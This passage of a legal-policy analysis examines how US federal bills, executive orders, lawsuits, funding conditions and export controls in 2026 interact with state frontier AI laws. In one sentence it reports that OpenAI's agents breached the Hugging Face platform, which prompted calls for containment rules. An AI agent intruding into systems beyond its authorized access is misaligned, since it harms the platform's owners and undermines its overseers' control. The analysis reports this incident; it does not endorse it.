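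In July, both lead sponsors presented the bill as a way to create one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Trahan as promising developers "a single, clear national standard", but by November she was proposing something different.

### Trahan's floor

On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section outline that replaces the bar on state obligations with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released bill text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would also face disclosure and audit rules when they use AI to create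 its own successors with little human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

The table applies all four texts to five state measures. It uses the House version of the 2025 moratorium and assumes each state law is already in force. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. TRAIGA, a Texas law, bans, among other things, developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. The last row covers the parts of laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act that protect minors from chatbots.

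| State measure | 2025 moratorium (ten years) | GAAIA section 121 (three years) | FRONTIER Act section 9(b) (no end date) | November 2026 floor outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's TFAIA | Gives way | Gives way; whistleblower rules uncertain | Probably gives way, depending on "new"; whistleblower rules probably stand | Uncertain: stricter than the federal bill on some points, laxer on others |
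| Illinois's AISMA audit duty | Gives way | Gives way | Probably gives way, depending on "new" | Uncertain: depends on how someone compares the two audit systems |
| California's AB 2013 | Gives way | Almost certainly gives way | Probably stands, because it does not concern catastrophic risk | Probably stands, if the floor covers the same three subjects |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Mostly gives way | Rules on development almost certainly give way; others probably stand | Probably stands | Probably stands, if the floor covers the same three subjects |
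| Child-safety law for chatbots | Probably gives way | Uncertain: depends on whether companies must change how they train models | Stands, under the protection for minors | Probably stands, if the protection for minors remains |

The GAAIA column mostly follows Bullock's reading, which a court might not share. Some commentators have argued for a narrower reading, which would leave AB 2013 and TRAIGA in place. The last column is the least certain because judges would apply the statute's text, which is not yet public.

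California's whistleblower protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act as introduced, even if the rest of the TFAIA did not. The bill has no whistleblower section, and its three subjects cover disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

### Who decides what is "more protective"

A federal floor is easy to apply when a law sets a single number. A state minimum wage of $15, for example, is higher than the federal minimum of $7.25. A floor is harder to apply to frontier AI laws because they contain dozens of duties, and a state law can be stricter than the federal one on some and laxer on others.

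Coverage alone makes it hard to say whether the FRONTIER Act or state law is more protective, because each would cover some companies that the other would not. The state laws use a test of $500 million in annual revenue. The federal bill as introduced would instead cover developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A startup that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on its models over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent $900 million on AI over three years would be a large developer in California but not under the federal bill.

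Penalties are equally hard to rank. For a second violation that lasts one day, New York allows a fine of up to $3 million and the federal bill allows up to $1 million. But the federal bill counts each day as a separate violation, so its maximum reaches $10 million after ten days. New York's total would depend on how a court counted the violations.

The answer also depends on whether a court compares the laws duty by duty, subject by subject, or as wholes. If it compares individual duties, each stricter state duty survives, and a developer must combine federal rules with pieces of several state laws. If it compares whole laws, a state could lose a strict rule on one subject because its rules on another were weak. Comparing the laws by subject, such as audits or incident reporting, would fall in between. Even within one subject, an incident rule with a 24-hour deadline that applied only to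 deaths would still be hard to rank against a 72-hour rule that also covered stolen model weights.

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer delay its public report on a model released confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department gets the report on time. A state might require immediate publication to keep the public informed. If publication helped attackers, the stricter state rule might protect people less, and a court could find that it obstructed the purpose of the federal law.

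Congress has assigned this kind of decision in different ways. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, preserves state rules that are "more stringent," a term that federal regulations define mostly by comparing individual provisions. Judges apply that definition when a dispute reaches court. Under a 1999 financial privacy law, a federal agency (now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) determines whether a state law gives consumers greater protection.

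If Trahan's bill doesn't say who decides whether a state law is more protective, the courts will decide. A developer could sue to stop a state from enforcing its law, or wait for the state to sue and then raise preemption as a defense. Courts in different states might disagree for years. The Commerce Department would probably decide faster and more consistently, but under an administration opposed to state AI laws, it could find that few of them were more protective. Congress could reduce the need for these decisions by listing in the act the points on which states may go further, such as shorter reporting deadlines, more frequent audits and higher fines.

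### The bill after the elections

The FRONTIER Act had made little progress before the November 2026 elections. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed for a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted new language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

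Democrats then won both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also make the federal standard a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

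The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. If the FRONTIER Act expires, Trahan or another member would have to reintroduce it under a new number, so revisions to its text may matter more than its committee record.

A bill that set a federal floor could probably pass the new House on Democratic votes alone. In the Senate, even if every Democrat supported it, it would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. The White House asked in March for preemption that a floor would not provide, and President Trump could veto the bill. An override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing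 of any law uncertain under divided government.

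## Overriding state law without an act of Congress

On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to restrain state AI laws without Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed federal officials to sue states over their AI laws, withhold broadband money from them and look for existing federal powers that could displace those laws. A year later, no court had struck down a state AI law as a result.

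### Why a president cannot cancel a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties override conflicting state law, but the clause does not mention executive orders. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials he supervises. It can bind anyone else only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president the power to do so. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills by executive order during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

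The Court applied the same principle to state law in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused because its procedural rules barred another hearing, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Bush was at least trying to meet a treaty obligation, while Trump's order rests on a policy preference for light regulation.

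The order requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law" and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. California's TFAIA took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and developers had to comply with the state law. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," as Broadband Breakfast reported.

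### Lawsuits and the Colorado case

Trump told Attorney General Pam Bondi to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and she announced it to Justice Department staff on January 9, 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo gave three possible grounds for a challenge: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The task force cannot displace a law by itself, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) points out, so it has to persuade a judge.

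The department's first case concerned Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or medical care, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Companies that used such systems had to assess the systems' effects every year. Colorado planned to start enforcing the act on June 30, 2026.

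xAI sued on April 9. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), it argued that the act would force it to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to match the state's views on fairness, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argued that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, because the act applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

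On April 24 the federal government asked to join the case, and the court agreed. This was the Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The act covered unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, and the department argued that a company could prevent these only by taking race and sex into account. The act also exempted the use of AI to increase diversity, which the department described as permission to discriminate.

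Colorado could plausibly reply that the act's definition covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, and that federal employment law has restricted some unintentional discrimination since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). No judge ruled on the dispute. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the company's request for an injunction was pending (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notice to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

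The lawsuits probably put pressure on Colorado's legislature, but it also had other reasons to change the law. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) recounts, and in 2025 the legislature had postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026. The federal government got much of what it wanted, but no court ruling it could cite against other states.

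The Justice Department had announced no suit against the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws by early December 2026. It could not easily reuse its Colorado argument, because those laws do not require companies to equalize outcomes between groups. A memorandum of October 13 created a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the earlier group's open cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its main purpose as coordinating enforcement against foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse AI. The task force also handles civil suits, which were the earlier group's only responsibility.

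### Conditions on broadband money

The federal government can offer states money on the condition that they change their laws. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such a condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money and not be coercive.

Trump's order applies this method to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. States have planned their networks, and about $21 billion remains. They hope to spend it on related "non-deployment" activities, such as training workers and connecting patients to doctors online. The order would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this money, as far as federal law allows.

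The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the onerous laws by March 11, 2026. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, was to issue the funding conditions by the same date. NTIA must explain in its notice how fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband projects, apparently to show that the condition relates to the purpose of the money.

The administration's main difficulty is that the president is trying to set this condition himself, whereas Congress set the one in *Dole*. The 2021 act lets NTIA approve further uses of the money that serve the program's goals, but it does not mention AI laws. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities over their immigration policies without authority from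 Congress. States could add that in 2025 the Senate refused to tie broadband money to AI laws.

Coercion would be harder for a state to prove. The Supreme Court found it in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where states that declined to expand Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, risked losing federal payments worth more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. Broadband funding is much smaller and is paid only once, but it can still matter to a small state. New Hampshire has nearly $200 million left for non-deployment activities, more than ten times what it received for building networks (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

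NTIA repeatedly missed its own deadlines. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026) reported that the conditions were due in March, then expected in June, then during the summer. On September 3 the agency released rules for a new round of construction bids but postponed guidance on other uses of the funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) noted that the later guidance still had to specify which states lose money over their AI laws. At the end of September a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for that guidance. No list of onerous laws appears to have become public by early December, so states have had to guess which laws would cost them money.

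California is already disputing a similar condition. NTIA requires states to exempt companies that receive BEAD money from state net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state accepted its funding in November but maintained that it could keep enforcing its law. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that NTIA had not changed its position. If the dispute reaches court, the judgment could show how far NTIA may use broadband grants to change state law.

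The order also asks every agency to consider whether it could make discretionary grants conditional on states promising not to enforce AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. To impose that condition, an agency would need permission in the statute that authorizes its grant program.

### The trade and communications commissions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Trump instructed it to explain when that ban displaces state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". On July 1, 2026, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement.

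Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers a model toward goals they did not ask for, including ideological ones. For example, an employer might buy a model to rank job applicants by expected performance, while a state requires the developer to adjust the rankings so that men and women do equally well. The FTC's view is that the developer would have to deceive the employer to obey the state. FTC (2026) named Colorado's act as an example and called such a law "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

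The theory may fail in this example because the developer could obey both laws by telling the employer about the adjustment, at least if disclosure is enough to prevent deception. A policy statement also describes only how an agency reads the law and does not itself bind the states. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar claim by the Food and Drug Administration, made in the introduction to a rule, that federal labeling law displaced state lawsuits. A court would decide for itself whether the FTC Act conflicts with a particular state law.

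EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, and the digital rights group EFF (2026) agreed. EFF added that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make the problem worse. It also warned that vague standards would let officials pressure companies informally. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

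Even a final version of the proposal would probably not affect the frontier laws, because none of the three acts requires a model to give a false answer. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the proposal also allows companies to block illegal content and prevent cyberattacks. The FTC would therefore have a weak case against a state law that made a model refuse to help with an attack.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has the assignment most directly related to state frontier AI laws. Trump told its chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman has 90 days to start it after the Commerce Department identifies the state laws it considers onerous, so Commerce's delay has also held up the FCC.

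A valid FCC rule can displace state law, but only if Congress has given the commission power over the subject. The Supreme Court said so in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a case about the commission's attempt to control how states calculated telephone companies' costs. Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio. The FCC does not regulate banks just because they have websites, which suggests that it cannot regulate chatbots just because they reach users over wires.

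Courts have limited the FCC's power even over internet providers. After the commission gave up most of its authority to regulate them, it tried to stop states from adopting net neutrality rules. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that attempt in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), reasoning that the commission could not bar state rules in an area where it had no power to regulate. An FCC standard on how developers test models for biological weapons risks would be much further from the commission's ordinary work than rules for internet providers.

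### A letter to Utah

The White House has also discouraged state legislation simply by objecting to it. HB 286, Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill in Utah, would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have required a published child protection plan from those developers whose chatbots had a million monthly users and could foreseeably be used by children.

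The bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill then died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but Republicans control the Utah legislature, and many of them had political reasons not to defy a Republican president. The senators may also have had their own objections, so the letter's effect is unknown.

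National figures suggest that federal pressure had a limited effect. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the states without one were still in session. He found no clear link between the decline and party control or the amount of BEAD money at stake. States did turn toward child safety and data centers, which Trump's order excludes from its proposed preemptive federal statute. The Democratic governors of New York and Illinois, who had less reason to fear the president's disapproval, signed their states' frontier laws in their present form after the order.

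### Burdens on trade between states

The executive order accuses some states of regulating beyond their borders. This is a claim under the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate trade. It limits state laws even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject. A developer could challenge the TFAIA on this ground, and the Justice Department could support the developer or try to bring its own case.

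The rule is strictest on discrimination against businesses from other states. California would have a strong defense on this point, because the TFAIA treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, and several of the companies with the heaviest duties under it are based in California.

A challenger would therefore probably argue that California is controlling activity outside the state. A developer might train a model in Tennessee and test it in Washington, and still have to follow California's rules on what to publish about the work. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because its practical effect is to control business outside the state. That case concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although almost all the pork sold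 in California came from farms elsewhere.

Unlike California's pork law, which applied to sales within the state, the TFAIA defines a frontier developer by the computing power it used, with no reference to sales in California. A company that trained and sold its models entirely outside California could argue that the state has no authority over it. A court could avoid the problem by reading the act to cover only companies that do business in California, as nearly every large American developer does.

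Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may also strike down a law that treats everyone equally if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of at its existing plant in California. The grower would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant, and Arizona's only benefit would have been a better reputation for its fruit.

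The pork producers also lost under *Pike*, but no single reason had a majority. The producers said California's law would raise farmers' production costs by about 9 percent. Three justices thought judges could not weigh this cost against a moral interest in treating animals well. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate trade. These five justices made a majority for dismissing the case. Six justices said that courts could still use the *Pike* test for laws that do not discriminate.

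A judge applying the test to the TFAIA would start with the burden. No reliable estimate of the act's cost exists, so suppose that each large developer spends an extra $5 million a year on its framework, risk summaries and incident reporting. That would be less than 1 percent of any large developer's revenue. A share of revenue is a different measure from the pork farmers' production costs, but the burden looks much lighter than theirs. Under *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), a developer would also have to show harm to the interstate market, not just to its own profits. The TFAIA does not ban any model or require companies to move work to California.

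The judge would then consider the benefits to California. If ten developers each spent $5 million a year, the act would cost $50 million a year, or $1 billion over 20 years. Preventing one incident in that time that would have caused $1 billion in property damage in California would cover the cost, and any lives saved would be an additional benefit. Nobody can say with confidence how many incidents the act will prevent, but this uncertainty favors California because the challenger must show that the burden is clearly excessive.

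A challenger would have a much stronger case if state laws conflicted, for example if one state required developers to publish a dangerous test result and another forbade it. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver going from one state to the other had to stop and change them. Today's frontier laws do not conflict in this way, because a developer can write one framework for all three states.

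Because the dormant Commerce Clause protects Congress's own power, Congress may authorize state laws that would otherwise violate the clause, as long as it does so clearly. A federal law that set minimum rules for frontier developers and expressly allowed states to impose stricter ones would probably defeat most claims under the clause.

### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. This matters for the three frontier laws because they mainly require companies to publish information. Whether a court upheld these requirements would depend heavily on how strictly it reviewed them.

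Courts are most lenient toward laws that require a business to give customers plain facts about its products. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the disclosure usually need only be reasonably related to a legitimate state purpose, and it must not be unduly burdensome. Other rules on commercial speech generally must directly advance a substantial public interest. Courts may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, when the government forces a company to express an opinion on a controversial subject.

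xAI is testing these categories in its challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data. The summary that the act requires must state, among other things, whether the developer used synthetic data (data that software produced). In a suit against the state, xAI claims that the act forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains.

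A federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge reasoned that the summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help the public choose between competing models, and concluded that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment (extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, March 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief supported disclosure and argued that technology companies otherwise control what the public can learn about their systems.

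The appeal judges seemed doubtful of xAI's case at a hearing on November 18, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Questions at a hearing are weak evidence of how the court will rule, and the appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily.

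Lawfare argues that the level of scrutiny chosen will affect other AI transparency laws too. A win for California would help defend the TFAIA's simpler requirements, such as listing a model's release date and intended uses. It would help less with the required summary of a developer's catastrophic risk assessments, because estimating whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes judgment, while describing training data is mostly a matter of fact.

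The Ninth Circuit has rejected some laws that required companies to make such judgments. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that the TFAIA likewise forces it to discuss a disputed subject in terms the state has chosen.

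California could answer that those laws concerned opinions about lawful speech, while the TFAIA concerns physical dangers such as weapons and loss of control. The act also lets developers state their own view of the risks and redact trade secrets. The distinction seems reasonable, but no appeals court has yet ruled on it for a frontier AI law. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

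The administration has a reason not to want too broad a victory for xAI, because the First Amendment limits the federal government as well as the states. If courts held that requiring developers to publish risk assessments is unconstitutional, the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules and any FCC standard would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

### Foreign affairs

Trump's order describes AI as a race with foreign adversaries, and the federal government has primary authority over foreign affairs. The Supreme Court has sometimes struck down state laws on that ground. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust victims and their heirs could claim on them. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle these claims through a voluntary fund. The Court held,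 five to four, that California's law was preempted because it interfered with the president's policy.

*Garamendi* is the closest a president has come to displacing a disclosure law like the TFAIA without an act of Congress. But the California law in that case interfered with a specific agreement Clinton had made with another government. In *Medellín*, the Court later treated *Garamendi* as part of a narrow line of cases on settling international claims, where Congress had long accepted the president's role. A general wish to beat foreign competitors would be a much weaker basis for overriding state law, since many state laws on taxes, energy and labor also affect American companies that compete abroad.

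The first Trump administration made a similar argument against California's agreement with Quebec to link their markets in carbon emission permits, but a federal district court rejected it in 2020. A president who signed an agreement with another country on sharing reports of AI incidents would have a better case against a state law that obstructed it, although courts might still confine *Garamendi* to claims settlements. An export rule based on a federal statute would override a conflicting state law under ordinary preemption.

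### The limit on Congress itself

Under *Murphy v. NCAA*, Congress may regulate companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The federal law in that case barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not make betting itself a crime. New Jersey repealed parts of its own betting ban, and sports leagues sued, arguing that even the repeal counted as authorization. The Supreme Court saw no difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one, and it compared the federal law to placing "federal officers" in state legislatures with the power to stop votes.

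The same limit would apply to a federal act that simply forbade legislatures to vote on AI bills. But a federal law can be worded as a prohibition on states and still be valid. The Court in *Murphy* approved of the airline deregulation law, which is worded this way but protects airlines from state regulation. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is worded this way too and would probably be valid for the same reason, since it protects developers and comes with federal duties for them.

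Congress also may not force state officials to run a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not make local police carry out background checks on gun buyers. Congress could take over incident reporting for frontier models, but it could not order California's Office of Emergency Services to collect the reports. It could ask the office to help, or offer the state money for its help.

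## Federal bodies and their powers over a single model

Federal agencies already intervene in individual frontier models, although Congress has passed no law for this. They can test a model if its developer agrees, or they can invoke an older statute written for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules in this way, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, withdrew two models from all its customers. The FRONTIER Act would give the department a dedicated emergency power, with deadlines and hearings.

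### Testing by consent

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current name in June 2025. NIST is not a regulator, and CAISI cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company. It relies on agreements in which developers give its staff access to models and receive the findings. In 2025 its testers found flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them.

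No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could close it. According to Bullock, the GAAIA draft would have written CAISI into law, moved it out of NIST and authorized $100 million a year for it. The House Science Committee's text of a separate bill, H.R. 9363, would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the Commerce Department within 60 days of passage. None of the AI bills that the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

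President Trump created a second testing program on June 2, 2026, this one mainly under security officials. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They had until August 1, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST.

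This definition depends on a model's cyber skills, while the one in the state laws depends on the computing power used to train the model. A model trained with 10^25 operations could qualify, while a much larger model that was poor at hacking might not. The order does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This arrangement is meant to get the model to organizations that defend critical infrastructure before attackers have it. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or any other requirement for approval before release.

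Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) says Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes "significant institutional architecture" behind the order's voluntary form. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed it could also act without a developer's consent. Developers may therefore doubt that they can safely refuse a request for early access.

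The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine objects to the secrecy, warning in *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that officials could widen or narrow the scope of their reviews without telling the public. There is a plausible case for keeping the tests classified, because publishing them would show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike.

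*Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that a nonprofit ethics group sued the administration in federal court in Washington on September 1 for information about what the group called a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Federal disclosure law lets agencies withhold properly classified material and confidential business information, so even if the group wins, it may obtain letters and agreements but not the tests.

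### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will oversee everyone involved.

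The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it contains no penalty and gives no agency the power to enforce it. If a company falsely told customers that it followed the accord, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive, but this would be hard to prove because each company decides what its controls are. The signatories also left room for later legislation, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

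The same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The name change gives the agencies no new power over developers.

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. The force can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but like an executive order, it cannot bind a developer unless a statute authorizes it. It is separate from the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force.

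### The Fable 5 export order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with what Bullock describes as unprecedented cyber capabilities. On June 12, Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either of two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or giving any foreign person access to them. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

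The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company disabled both models for all customers. It probably had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign persons. A student on a temporary visa would count as one, for instance, while a permanent resident would not, and neither is likely to have told Anthropic their immigration status.

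Anthropic announced the order the day it arrived, and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. A press release that day, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), quoted the company as accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Anthropic wanted the government to do this through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

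Commerce then allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. It ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive*. The restriction had lasted 18 days.

### Whether access is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports that could threaten national security. The department can impose this requirement on a specific company through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a license for a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether such a letter fits an AI model that people use over the internet.

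Commerce relied on a regulation about military intelligence uses in a fixed list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreigners from every country, and Commerce did not explain in it what military intelligence use the models enabled. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section fits better, but it still applies only to what counts as an export.

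Sending a model's weights to another country would almost certainly be an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An ordinary Fable user, however, receives only answers to requests, never the weights or the code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

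Commerce's best reply involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer the technology, access could amount to a slow release of it. The Harvard essay doubts this argument because the rules for ordinary software do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program inside the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

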